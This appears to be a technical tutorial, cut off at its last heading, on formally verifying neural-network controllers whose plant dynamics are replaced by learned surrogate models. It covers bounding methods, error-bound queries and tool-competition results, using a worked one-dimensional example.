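# Verifying neural-network controllers with learned dynamics models: input-space partitioning and error bounds

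## The control loop and what a verifier proves about it

A neural-network controller is a trained network that repeatedly takes in numbers describing a machine's condition and outputs a command to steer it. Researchers have built such controllers for cars, aircraft, quadrotors and spacecraft. Verifying a controller means proving mathematically that the machine will stay out of a set of bad conditions from every starting condition in some range, including those nobody has tested.

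Such a proof needs a model of the machine, because whether a command is safe depends on how the machine responds to it. The model is usually a set of equations. If the equations are missing or too hard for the proof software to handle, engineers can train a second neural network to imitate the machine and use that network in the safety proof. This only helps if they also prove a limit on how far the network's predictions can differ from the machine's behavior. They commonly do this by dividing the range of conditions into small boxes and bounding the error on each one.

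### States, actions and the loop

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the command, determines what the system does next. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which presents the results of a yearly competition between verification tools, describes a typical case, adaptive cruise control. The state holds the position, speed and acceleration of a car and of the car in front. The command, or action, is an acceleration that a small network (five layers of 20 neurons) sets every 0.1 seconds. The verifier, the program that attempts the proof, must determine whether the gap between the cars can fall below a safe distance in the five seconds after the car in front slows down.

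The transition function f is the rule that turns the present state and the action into what happens next. The controller π is the network that picks the action from the state. In discrete time f gives the next state directly, and Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the two together as

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)).

The loop is closed because the controller's output changes the state, and the changed state is the controller's next input. In continuous time, f instead gives the state's rate of change, ẋ = f(x, u), where u is the action. Physical laws are usually written in this form, but the controller still tends to read the state at fixed moments and hold its command until the next reading. Sasaki and colleagues discretize their continuous benchmarks with the Euler step, which multiplies the rate of change by a short time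 Δt and adds the result to the present state. Because the Euler step is an approximation, a proof about the discrete version applies only to that version.

A system with a single state variable is small enough to check by hand, and it serves here as the running example:

- region of interest: X = [0, 1]
- true system: x′ = f(x) + u, with f(x) = x²/2
- controller: π(x) = 0.5·ReLU(0.5 − x)
- surrogate: N(x) = 0.25x + 0.5·ReLU(x − 0.5)

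Here x′ is the state one step later, and ReLU(z), the rectified linear unit, is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The system adds the control to f(x), so f depends on x alone. Without control, the state shrinks towards 0. The controller pushes the state up when it is below 0.5 and does nothing above that, and the state settles near 0.177 from any starting point in X.

The surrogate is a network that stands in for f. Its graph has two straight pieces that meet at 0.5. It equals x²/2 at 0, 0.5 and 1 and is slightly too high everywhere else. An f this simple doesn't need a surrogate, but it lets readers work out the right answer by hand and compare it with what a verifier would report.

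### Testing and proof

Testing means running the loop from a number of starting states and watching what happens. The simulations in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) show clearly how much this can miss. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn. Its logic began as a very large table, which researchers compressed by a factor of 1000 into 45 neural networks. Bak and Tran simulated random encounters in batches of 1.5 million, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the system, and ran a hundred batches for each of two situations. They counted a collision when the aircraft passed within 500 feet of each other. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch had 17.07 collisions on average. With the aircraft converging vertically as well, the average was 0.07, or about seven collisions in 150 million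 runs, so well over ninety of the hundred batches had none.

The system was still unsafe. Bak and Tran also worked backwards from the collision states to find starting states that could lead to them, and this search usually produced a real collision in under a minute. It found a collision at 964.1 feet per second. Random testing found few collisions, and those in the converging case all involved an aircraft flying at 343 feet per second or less, which could wrongly suggest that only slow aircraft are at risk.

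Training does not determine what the controller or the surrogate does between the sampled inputs. Suppose the controller of the running example had three more neurons, which add the term 100·(ReLU(x − 0.60) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.61) + ReLU(x − 0.62)). This term is zero on all of X except between 0.60 and 0.62, where it rises to 1 and falls back. Tests at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 would give the same results as before, yet from x = 0.61 the state would now jump to about 1.19, outside X. Adding the same three neurons to the surrogate N would leave its error at those eleven points unchanged, but a safety proof that used N would then describe a different system from the real one. Training seldom produces such a neat spike, but more samples cannot rule one out because, as Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, there are infinitely many inputs, and even the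 finite number that a computer can represent is far too large to test. Ruling it out requires a bound on the network's output over the whole region.

### One decision or a whole trajectory

Much of the work on verifying networks concerns a single run of the network. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification and separate it from multi-step verification, which concerns what happens over time. (A policy is a controller, and reinforcement learning trains one by trial and reward.)

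A step-wise question specifies a network, a set of inputs, and a set of outputs that count as unsafe. The verifier must determine whether any input in the set leads to an unsafe output. Marzari and colleagues use the example of a robot that chooses between going forward, left and right based on laser range readings. To allow for sensor noise, the input set contains all readings close to those the robot would get with an obstacle straight ahead. The property is that the network never picks "forward" for these inputs, which does not depend on how the robot moves. The multi-step version requires that no trajectory from a set of initial states ever reaches a set of collision states, so stating it requires a transition function.

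Control engineers make nearly the same distinction between open-loop properties, which belong to the network alone, and closed-loop properties. Proving an open-loop property does not prove a closed-loop one. In the running example, the network has the open-loop property that its control always lies between 0 and 0.25 on X. If we replace x²/2 with 1.5x, this property still holds because the network has not changed, but the state 1 now goes to 1.5. Marzari and colleagues note that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as errors build up over many steps.

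Many papers have proved or tested open-loop properties of the ACAS Xu networks. A well-known one is that the system commands a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran instead analyzed the closed loop and found collisions, even though they assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every command, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. In one collision, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system commanded a turn that took it back in.

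Fewer tools address the harder question of multi-step verification. Nearly all the methods that Marzari and colleagues tabulate are step-wise. They also complain that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks, which seems a little strong, since the competition that Sasaki and colleagues report is in its eighth round and has 12 closed-loop benchmarks, including controllers trained by reinforcement learning. However, only four tools took part in 2026.

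### Reachable sets and invariant sets

A closed loop is safe if no trajectory from the permitted starting states enters the unsafe set. The direct way to prove this is to track all trajectories together. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) defines R₀ as the set of starting states and R_{t+1} as the set of states the closed loop can reach in one step from R_t. If none of these sets intersects the unsafe set, the loop is safe for the number of steps computed. In the running example, if R₀ is all of X, then R₁ is [0.125, 0.5] and R₂ is roughly [0.125, 0.195].

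For most systems that contain a neural network, computing these reachable sets exactly takes too long, so verifiers compute larger sets that contain them. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the true set, so the safety proof holds for the real loop. Sampled trajectories show only some of the states the loop can reach and may miss an unsafe one.

The extra size compounds because each step starts from the enlarged set of the step before. One of the 2026 benchmarks was a spacecraft that has to keep its speed within a limit for 40 seconds while docking. It looked stable in simulation, but the set computed by the tool CORA grew uncontrollably, and CORA could not prove anything. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, gives this compounding as the reason reachability tools only cover finite time horizons, and points to invariance as the alternative.

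An invariant set is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. In the running example, X itself is invariant. For any state in X, f(x) lies between 0 and 0.5 and the control lies between 0 and 0.25, so the next state lies between 0 and 0.75, which is inside X. The same argument applies to every later step, so a one-step calculation guarantees that the state stays in X at all future times. In larger systems, invariant sets are hard to find because most candidate sets are not invariant.

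### What "verified" and "unknown" mean

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it also proves every true property and refutes every false one. Safety depends on soundness, not completeness. A sound but incomplete method works with enlarged sets, and Albarghouthi stresses that when it fails to prove a property, we do not know whether the property holds.

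The verifier α,β-CROWN, which Li and colleagues describe, works in three stages. It first searches for a counterexample by following the gradient towards a violation from many starting points. If it finds none, it computes one quick set of bounds, which is sound but may be too loose to settle the question. In that case it turns to branch and bound, which splits the input region and bounds the pieces separately. This last stage is complete in principle but runs under a time limit, so the result can be verified, falsified or unknown. A system with an unknown result may still be safe. Of CORA's 23 results in the 2026 competition, 14 were proofs (one of them on a smaller starting set than the benchmark specified), seven were counterexamples and two were unknown, including the one for the docking spacecraft.

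A soundness guarantee also applies only to the system that was analysed. Bak and Tran analysed a version of the ACAS Xu loop that rounds the state to a grid before it runs the networks, which leaves a finite number of network inputs to check. They proved their method sound for this rounded system. They also proved a kind of completeness: if one keeps refining the grid, the method ends either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a collision in the original one. The collision is real because they replay it on the original networks, but they say that the proof does not make the original system safe. This limitation applies to the proof they obtained when they restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1000 and 1200 feet per second, which took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. Similarly, a proof that uses a surrogate for the transition function does not cover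 the original system without a bound on the difference between the two.

### Bounding a ReLU network on a box

Every method above relies on computing bounds on the output that hold for every input in a box. A box is a range for each input variable, so in one dimension it is an interval.

The simplest way is to push intervals through the network one operation at a time. Adding two quantities adds their lower ends and their upper ends. Multiplying by a positive constant scales both ends, and a negative constant also swaps them. ReLU never decreases, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends. For the surrogate on X:

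- 0.25x lies in [0, 0.25]
- x − 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies in [0, 0.5], and half of it in [0, 0.25]
- N(x), the sum, lies in [0, 0.5]

That happens to be exact, as is the interval [0, 0.25] computed the same way for the controller. Suppose the next state must never exceed 0.6 in the loop with the surrogate, x′ = N(x) + π(x). Adding the two intervals gives [0, 0.75], so the proof fails, even though the true range is [0.125, 0.5] and the property holds. The figure 0.75 combines N = 0.5, which occurs only at x = 1, with π = 0.25, which occurs only at x = 0. An apparent violation that comes from loose bounds, and that no actual state produces, is called a spurious counterexample. In Albarghouthi's simpler example of the same weakness, a network computes x − x, which is always 0, but interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1] for x in [0, 1] because it does not track which input produced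 which value.

Linear relaxation keeps that record. In place of two numbers it encloses each nonlinear operation between two straight lines, so the bounds remain functions of x. Say the input z of a ReLU ranges over [a, b]. If b ≤ 0 the output is 0, and if a ≥ 0 the output is z, and no approximation is necessary. If a is negative and b positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, the points (a, 0) and (b, b). The freedom in α is useful, because different lower lines are tight in different places.

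For the surrogate, z = x − 0.5 ranges over [−0.5, 0.5]. The upper line has slope 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, and it works out as ReLU(x − 0.5) ≤ 0.5x. Putting this into N gives

N(x) ≤ 0.25x + 0.5·0.5x = 0.5x for every x in [0, 1].

The highest value of this line on X is 0.5, no better than the interval bound, but the line gives a tighter upper bound on N when x is small. The controller's upper line is π(x) ≤ 0.25 − 0.25x, which falls as x rises. Adding the two lines gives N(x) + π(x) ≤ 0.25 + 0.25x, which is at most 0.5 and so proves the requirement of 0.6. Lower lines with α = 0 for the surrogate and α = 0.5 for the controller add up to exactly 0.125, so linear relaxation recovers the true range in this case, which it rarely does for larger networks.

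Everett measured how much the relation between state and action matters on a standard test system, a double integrator (in effect a mass pushed along a line) with a small ReLU controller. A separate analysis bounded the controller's output first and then let any state receive any action within those bounds. A joint analysis carried the controller's linear bounds into the equations of motion. Everett defined the error as the area of the computed box divided by that of the tightest box around sampled states, minus one. The error was 654,556 for the separate analysis and 1,590 for the joint one, at about the same running time. Splitting the starting set into 16 cells reduced the joint analysis's error to 34.

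A network with many layers needs the same step many times. Li and colleagues work backwards from the output. They replace each ReLU in the last layer with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight that multiplies it, then substitute the layer before, and continue until only the input variables are left. This gives one linear function below the whole network and one above it, and the extreme values of a linear function on a box lie at its corners. The procedure takes about as much computation as a gradient. The lines fit worse as the box gets larger, so verifiers split boxes.

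The bound of 0.5 holds for the loop that uses N. It does not yet cover the loop that uses x²/2, where the next state also depends on the surrogate's error.

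## Deciding whether to replace a known transition function with a network

To carry the bound of 0.5 over from the surrogate N to the real system, we would have to prove a limit on how far N can be from x²/2. If we have the formula for f, we can avoid that work by keeping f in the proof. We can enclose f with polynomials, enclose it between piecewise-linear functions, or pass it unchanged to a verifier that accepts general formulas. A few years ago there was a strong practical reason to train a surrogate instead, but newer tools have largely removed it.

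### Taylor models

A Taylor model is a polynomial p together with an interval I. It encloses a function g on a box if g(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in the box. To add two Taylor models, one adds their polynomials and their intervals. Similar rules cover multiplication, smooth functions such as sine, and integration over time. The tool Flow* uses integration to enclose the solutions of a differential equation, with one Taylor model for each short stretch of time. These models cover every moment, so the proof does not depend on an Euler step.

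In the running example, f is already a polynomial, so its interval is zero. The controller has a kink, which no polynomial matches exactly. One Taylor model for it on X is 0.1875 − 0.25x with the interval [−0.0625, 0.0625]. Adding the two gives

x′ ∈ x²/2 − 0.25x + 0.1875 + [−0.0625, 0.0625],

which lies between 0.09375 and 0.5. The true range is [0.125, 0.5], so the enclosure is slightly too large, but it proves that the next state of the real system never exceeds 0.6.

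*Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) fits a polynomial to samples of a trained controller's output and then bounds the largest gap between the polynomial and the network. It keeps the transition function f and replaces the controller, which is the reverse of using a surrogate for f. Both approaches need a proof that the replacement stays close to the original everywhere on a region.

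Their motivating example is TORA, a cart on a spring that a rotating weight has to bring to rest. The controller has 300 neurons. When they gave Flow* only the range of the controller's output, the computed sets became too large to continue after two control steps. With the polynomial, which keeps the relation between state and action, the computation ran past 20 steps.

Several later tools work similarly. POLAR also uses polynomial arithmetic, CROWN-Reach combines Flow* with linear bounds on the controller, and CORA represents sets of states by polynomials in a few bounded parameters. These tools need an explicit formula, and their polynomials can gain many terms as the number of state variables grows.

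### Piecewise-linear bounds: OVERT

Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) point out in *OVERT* that verifiers designed for neural networks, such as Reluplex, MIPVerify and ReluVal, supported only linear and piecewise-linear operations. These tools could analyze a ReLU controller but not a transition function f that contained a sine. The OVERT algorithm encloses f between piecewise-linear functions so that tools of this kind can analyze the controller and f together.

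It first breaks the formula into small equations with one operation each. For sin(x² + y − log z), these are v₁ = x², v₂ = log z, v₃ = v₁ + y − v₂ and v₄ = sin v₃. A product xy becomes exp(log x + log y), after a change of variables that makes both factors positive. Every remaining nonlinear operation has a single input.

OVERT then bounds each of these one-input functions from above and below. Where a function is convex (curves upwards), a chord between two points on its graph lies above it, and a tangent lies below it. Where it curves downwards, the roles swap. OVERT places the break points so that the area between the bound and the function is as small as possible. For a bound made of chords, this requires

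f′(xᵢ) = (f(xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₋₁)) / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁),

meaning that the slope of f at each break point equals the slope of the line joining the two neighboring points. A numerical error in solving this equation makes the bound less tight but not invalid, since any chord of a convex function lies above it. OVERT also shifts each bound outwards by a small margin to guard against rounding.

Applied to x²/2 on [0, 1] with two pieces, the condition puts the break point at 0.5. The upper bound therefore joins the points (0, 0), (0.5, 0.125) and (1, 0.5). Apart from the rounding margin, this is the same function as the surrogate N, but OVERT constructs it without training, and because x²/2 is convex, the function is never too low. The lower bound consists of the tangents at 0 and 1, which gives ReLU(x − 0.5). With these two bounds, the next state lies in [0, 0.5]. Adding a third piece to the lower bound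 raises the lower end of this interval to 0.125, its true value.

The last step turns the bounds and the controller into a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each of these variables shows which side of a kink an input is on. The solver minimizes and maximizes each state variable. OVERT uses the limits that the solver guarantees, not the best solutions it has found, so the computed set is never too small.

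OVERT can put several time steps into one program, which gives tighter sets but takes longer. For a pendulum with a controller of two 50-neuron layers, computing a new box at every step took under four minutes, but the boxes were too loose to prove the property. Linking up to ten steps at a time proved it in just under 12 minutes.

Sidrane and colleagues compared OVERT with two other tools on a pendulum over 25 steps and on TORA over 15, with a limit of 12 hours. dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas, ran out of time on the pendulum and took about three and a half hours on TORA. OVERT solved the same problems in 77 and 79 seconds, respectively. NNV, a tool that computes reachable sets, finished the pendulum in 483 seconds, but its sets were too loose to prove the property, and it ran out of time on TORA. OVERT took 99 and 232 seconds to compute reachable sets that proved both properties.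 The comparison with NNV should be treated with some caution because it covers only two problems and Sidrane and colleagues had to add discrete-time support to NNV themselves.

### Why surrogates were attractive, and what changed

A ReLU surrogate gets around the same limitation because it contains only operations that the older verifiers accept. It forms a single ReLU network with a ReLU controller, so no one has to derive bounds for each sine or product. The engineer also decides how large the surrogate is.

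The drawback of replacing f with a network is that someone has to prove an error bound, which enlarges the reachable set at every step. The solver also has to handle the surrogate's neurons. In OVERT's experiments, solving time depended much more on the 0/1 variables from the controller than on those from the bounds on f, which suggests that solving with a large surrogate could take longer than with the piecewise-linear bounds it replaces.

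Newer verifiers accept the transition function f without replacing it with a network. Li and colleagues describe the verifier's input as a computation graph, which represents a formula as elementary operations that pass their results to one another. The verifier needs a linear relaxation for each operation, and α,β-CROWN has relaxations for many operations, including sines, products and ReLU. A single graph can contain the transition function, the controller and the property.

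For the running example, this means giving the square its own pair of lines. On X, x²/2 lies below the chord 0.5x and above its tangent at 0.5, which is 0.5x − 0.125. The controller's upper line is still 0.25 − 0.25x, and its lower line with α = 1 is 0.25 − 0.5x. The upper lines add up to 0.25 + 0.25x, which is at most 0.5. The lower lines add up to 0.125, because the x terms cancel. The resulting interval, [0.125, 0.5], is the true range of the real system, and finding it doesn't require a surrogate or a proof of an error bound.

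### What the tool competitions found

The yearly competition of closed-loop verification tools shows what can be proved without replacing the equations with a network. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes five tools that ran on the same hardware. The 12 benchmarks came with differential equations, many containing sines and products, and the tools used these equations rather than trained surrogates. The table gives the time in seconds that four of the tools took to prove a selection of the properties.

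| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 3.1 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 26.8 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 9.7 | 2.8 | 232 | 25.0 |
| Single pendulum | 3.8 | 0.6 | 11.1 | 99.5 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | 66.7 | 2,399 | unknown |
| Attitude control | 3.4 | 3.5 | 5.7 | unknown |
| Quadrotor | 30.4 | 3,485 | unknown | unknown |
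| Spacecraft docking | unknown | not reported | unknown | unknown |

Across the instances they reported, CORA and CROWN-Reach each produced 14 proofs and seven counterexamples, JuliaReach produced 11 proofs and four counterexamples, and NNV produced nine and six. These totals allow only a rough comparison, because the tools did not all report on the same instances and up to eight of the instances are variants of one aircraft benchmark.

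The quadrotor, the most relevant case, has 12 state variables, and its equations contain products of sines and cosines and a sine divided by a cosine. CORA took half a minute. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set a hundred times narrower in six of the variables.

The fifth tool, immrax, analyzed a slightly different system in which the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals. Its time of 0.07 seconds for adaptive cruise control is therefore not directly comparable with the others. It also found that the single pendulum violates its specification, while the other four tools proved that the pendulum meets it. These results can both be right because the systems differ. For attitude control, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list immrax's result as a violation in their table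 but call the property verified in the text that describes the run.

A surrogate probably would not have helped with the hardest benchmarks. In the docking benchmark, the spacecraft's equations of motion are linear, but no tool proved the property for the full starting set. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. In the cart-pole benchmark, only CORA proved the property, and only for a starting set with each side cut to 40% of its length. The controller there acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so a surrogate would add its own error at each of 500 steps.

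The 2026 edition, published by Sasaki and colleagues in July, used the same benchmarks and did not include NNV. CORA returned the same verdict on all 23 of its instances, with similar times (33 seconds for the quadrotor). JuliaReach was notably faster on some benchmarks because its developers had reworked its Taylor-model libraries. But the benchmarks consist of short formulas and small controllers. In 2025 no network had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, so the competition provides little evidence about systems whose f is itself very large.

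### Where a surrogate can still help

Some formulas have slopes that grow without limit. For example, water leaves a tank at a rate proportional to the square root of its depth, and the slope of √x becomes infinite at 0. √x therefore has no Taylor expansion at 0 and no Lipschitz constant (L), the largest factor by which a function stretches the distance between two inputs. Straight lines can still bound a plain square root, because a chord lies below it and a tangent at any positive depth lies above it. An unbounded slope is therefore a reason to avoid Taylor models near that point, but the formula may not need to be replaced with a network.

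A ReLU surrogate has a finite maximum slope, so methods that require one can use it in place of f. But its error near the steep point falls slowly as the pieces get narrower. A chord of √x from 0 to h is off by as much as √h/4, so making the piece four times narrower only halves the maximum error. Since √x always increases, its values at the two ends of a cell bound all the values in between, and one can use this to prove the error bound there.

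A slow simulator is a better reason to train a surrogate. A simulator returns only the next state for a given input, and all three ways of keeping f require access to the operations inside f. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023), in *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, note that solving the differential equations on demand may work better when it is faster than running a network. When each simulation takes minutes, the network is much faster, but training it requires many of those simulations. The simulated points also do not give an error bound without further knowledge of f, such as a Lipschitz constant.

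The transition function may also be a very large learned model. A verifier for computation graphs can accept such a model in principle. One of Li and colleagues' examples has a learned transition function, but its network has only two hidden layers of 16 neurons. For a much larger model, it could take less computation to train a small surrogate, prove once that it stays close to the large model over a single step, and use the surrogate for the long trajectories. The one-step proof still has to handle the large model, and it does not show how well that model describes the machine.

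### Storing a transition table in a network

Majumdar and colleagues use networks to save memory. They design controllers by dividing the states and the commands into finite grids. For each grid state and command, a table lists all the grid states the system can reach after a fixed time. The table grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For a car model with five state variables, it had 30.7 million state-command pairs and took up about 364 gigabytes, more than the 100 gigabytes of memory on their machines.

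A network is trained on the entire table, which is read from disk in batches. For each state-command pair, the network predicts the center and radius of the box of reachable states. A second network does the same backwards in time, and the design algorithm uses it to find candidate states from which the system might reach the goal. The algorithm then uses the forward network to confirm or reject each candidate.

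The trained network still makes errors, so a box it predicts may miss states that the system can reach. To restore soundness, Majumdar and colleagues find the largest center error and the largest radius error across all table entries, and add both to every predicted radius. For example, if these errors are 0.02 and 0.01 and the network predicts a center of 0.30 and a radius of 0.05, the corrected radius is 0.08 and the box is [0.22, 0.38]. The true center lies between 0.28 and 0.32 and the true radius is at most 0.06, so the corrected box must contain the true one.

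This is a proof because the check covers every entry in a finite table. The same calculation on sampled points of a continuous region would only be a test. Overfitting, the usual worry with large networks, does not matter here because every input the network will receive was in the training data.

With this correction, one badly predicted entry enlarges the boxes for all the others. On average over six systems, the corrected forward network allowed 59% more transitions than the original table. Majumdar and colleagues therefore tried a second design, in which the network predicts the corners of the box as grid positions. A separate list stores the correct transitions for every pair where the predicted box misses a reachable state. This reduced the extra transitions to 3% on average but needed more memory. For the five-variable car, the two corrected networks took up 488 kilobytes, and the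 second design took up about 33 megabytes. For a small pendulum table, the second design saved less than a tenth of the memory.

Compression is slow. For the five-variable car, it took about 50 hours with the first design and 57 with the second, and finding the controller took several more hours. Compression also requires building the table first. In these experiments, Majumdar and colleagues built the tables from sampled trajectories, using a method that gives a level of confidence in the table rather than certainty. The correction guarantees that the network includes every transition in the table, but it can't add transitions that the table is missing.

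### Choosing a method

| What is known about f | Reasonable first choice | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Differential equation with smooth terms | Taylor models or similar polynomial sets | Sets may grow too large over long periods |
| Discrete-time formula, with a solver limited to piecewise-linear operations | Piecewise-linear bounds, as in OVERT | More pieces and time steps mean larger programs |
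| Formula that mixes sines, products and networks | Verifier for general computation graphs | Loose bounds on large boxes, so the region needs splitting |
| Formula with an unbounded slope | Piecewise-linear bounds, or a surrogate if the tool needs a finite slope | Error falls slowly near the steep point |
| Slow simulator without a formula | Surrogate | The error bound needs further knowledge of f |
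| Very large learned model | Small surrogate of that model | The one-step proof must still handle the large model |
| Finite table too big for memory | Network trained on the whole table and then corrected | The table must exist and be correct |

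## The extra queries that a learned model creates

When a verifier has the transition function f, it only has to determine whether the closed loop can reach an unsafe state. If engineers replace f with a surrogate N, they need answers to three questions, or queries. Each one is a search for a counterexample, and the property holds if the solver proves that there is none. For a loop like the running example, where x_{t+1} = f(x_t) + π(x_t), the searches are:

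- **Closeness:** find a state x in X with ‖f(x) − N(x)‖ > ε.
- **Containment:** find a permitted starting state from which the true loop leaves X.
- **Safety of the surrogate loop:** find a permitted starting state x₀ and disturbances d₀, d₁, …, each with ‖d_t‖ ≤ ε, such that x_{t+1} = N(x_t) + π(x_t) + d_t reaches an unsafe state.

Here ‖·‖ is the largest difference in any one coordinate. The disturbance d_t stands for the surrogate's unknown error at step t.

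### Closeness

Only the closeness query has to involve f, so its solver must handle the nonlinear terms of f as well as the neurons of N. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) uses the nonlinear solver dReal. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) bounds f above and below by linear functions on small cells, then uses a network verifier for the remaining check.

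The same query can be written as an optimization problem. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) maximizes the difference between a surrogate's prediction and the equation it approximates. The maximum is the smallest error bound that holds. In the running example, N(x) − f(x) is 0.25x − x²/2 for x up to 0.5, which peaks at 1/32, or 0.03125, when x = 0.25. The difference reaches the same maximum at x = 0.75. So ε = 0.03125 has no counterexample, but ε = 0.03 has one at x = 0.25.

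Training does not answer this query because it measures the error at only finitely many points. Machine-learning researchers usually use the average error on a held-out sample to estimate how well a network generalizes beyond its training data, but a safety proof needs the largest error over all states in X.

### A low test loss with 29 counterexamples

An experiment by Mathiesen and colleagues shows how different the average and the worst case can be. Their network predicts a whole trajectory from its starting state using Koopman theory, which describes a nonlinear system through a linear rule that acts on functions of the state. An encoder maps the starting state into a higher-dimensional space, a matrix moves it forward one step at a time, and a decoder turns each result back into a state.

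The system has two state variables, with

ẋ₁ = −0.05x₁ and ẋ₂ = x₁² − x₂.

Both variables start between −0.5 and 0.5, and the network predicts the next 50 states at intervals of 0.02. After training on 10,500 trajectories, it had a mean squared error of 0.002 on the validation data. These equations have an exact solution, so Mathiesen and colleagues could compare the network's predictions with the true trajectory from every starting state. They set the tolerance at 0.1.

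The verifier certified 99.03% of the domain in 162.60 seconds and found 29 counterexamples, each pairing a starting state with one output that is wrong by more than 0.1. All 29 came from two starting states, both near a corner of the domain, where training data are often thin. A trajectory that is wrong at one moment is likely to be wrong at others, which explains why two states produced so many counterexamples.

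A mean squared error of 0.002 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045, less than half the tolerance. But the mean squared error would be the same if a fifth of the predictions were off by 0.1 and the rest were perfect. The average can't rule out large errors or show where they are. The verifier's result is more useful because it locates them. The method leaves a whole cell uncertified if it finds a single counterexample there, so some of the remaining 0.97% of the domain is still within tolerance.

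Test error can also be a poor guide to how a surrogate behaves once its predictions feed back into its inputs. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) compares 14 networks that each replaced part of a physics simulation. The network type with the lowest one-step error on a common test set, 0.023, lasted a median of 21 steps in the loop, while the type with the highest error, 0.150, lasted 75. The test error was too crude to rank the networks, but this doesn't mean that higher error is better, since in closely matched pairs the longer-lasting network had slightly lower error.

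### Containment

The error bound does not apply outside X, where the surrogate may be badly wrong. If the state in the running example were 3, the true system would take it to 4.5 and then to about 10.1, while the surrogate would take it to 2, then 1.25, then 0.69. A proof that relied on N there would show the state returning to X when it actually grows without limit.

Once engineers have proved closeness, they can often prove containment without going back to f. Suppose that for every x in X, the predicted next state N(x) + π(x) lies inside X and at least ε from its boundary. The true next state differs from the prediction by at most ε, so it is also in X. The error bound therefore holds at that state too, and the same argument applies to every later step. This query involves only one step of two networks, so a network verifier such as α,β-CROWN can check it. The running example meets the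 condition because its predictions lie between 0.125 and 0.5.

Continuous-time systems have no next state to check, so Li and colleagues require that the rate of change never points outwards at the boundary of the box. A surrogate needs an extra margin, so where a variable is at its upper limit, N must predict that the variable falls at a rate of at least ε.

Many boxes fail these tests whatever the controller does. If the state consists of a position and a speed, an object at the upper limit of position that is still moving upwards will leave the box. The usual remedy is to look for an invariant set inside the box, using a function V that works like a measure of energy. Li and colleagues give a condition for loops with a disturbance w, which can represent the surrogate's error. For all states in the box with V(x) ≤ ρ, the next state x′ must lie in the box and satisfy

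V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w),

where κ is between 0 and 1 and ψ(w) is never more than some number v. The right-hand side is then at most (1 − κ)ρ + v, which is no more than ρ as long as v ≤ κρ. So a state that starts with V(x) ≤ ρ stays in that set. A less accurate surrogate makes v larger, and the proof then needs a larger set or a controller that reduces V faster.

A planner can also enforce containment by choosing where the system goes. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) defines a trusted domain around the training data, where an error bound holds, and accepts only plans that keep the system inside it. *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026) also relies on containment, although it concerns a learned controller and a known linear system. The controller's error can grow with the size of the state, so no single bound holds everywhere. The paper proves a lemma that trajectories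 from a certain set stay in the region where the bound holds.

This also suggests a use for partial results like the 99.03% in the Koopman experiment. Mathiesen and colleagues propose excluding the uncertified cells from the region of interest. Containment then means proving that the system stays in the certified part. If the uncertified cells are in a corner that the system never visits, that proof may be much easier than training a better network.

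### Why safety carries over

The three queries together are enough because of a short theorem, which Abate and colleagues prove in continuous time for systems without a separate controller. The discrete-loop version is as follows.

*Theorem.* If ‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in X, then every trajectory of the true loop that stays in X is also a trajectory of the surrogate loop with a disturbance of at most ε at each step.

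*Proof.* Let x₀, x₁, x₂, … be a trajectory of the true loop that stays in X, and define d_t = f(x_t) − N(x_t). Then

x_{t+1} = f(x_t) + π(x_t) = N(x_t) + π(x_t) + d_t,

and ‖d_t‖ ≤ ε because x_t is in X. ∎

If the true loop could reach an unsafe state without leaving X, the surrogate loop could therefore reach it too, under suitable disturbances. So a proof that the surrogate loop is safe under every disturbance of up to ε also covers the true loop. In the running example, adding the disturbance raises the upper bound on the surrogate loop's next state from 0.5 to 0.53125, so the real system's next state also meets the requirement of 0.6.

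The proof does not assume that f is smooth or has a Lipschitz constant. If the real system has a disturbance of size up to δ, Abate and colleagues require the network's error to be at most ε − δ, so that the total stays within ε. Containment is easy to overlook in their theorem because it is part of their definition of a trajectory, which must stay in X. The theorem therefore does not cover a system that leaves X, returns and then reaches an unsafe state.

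### Solving the query for the surrogate loop

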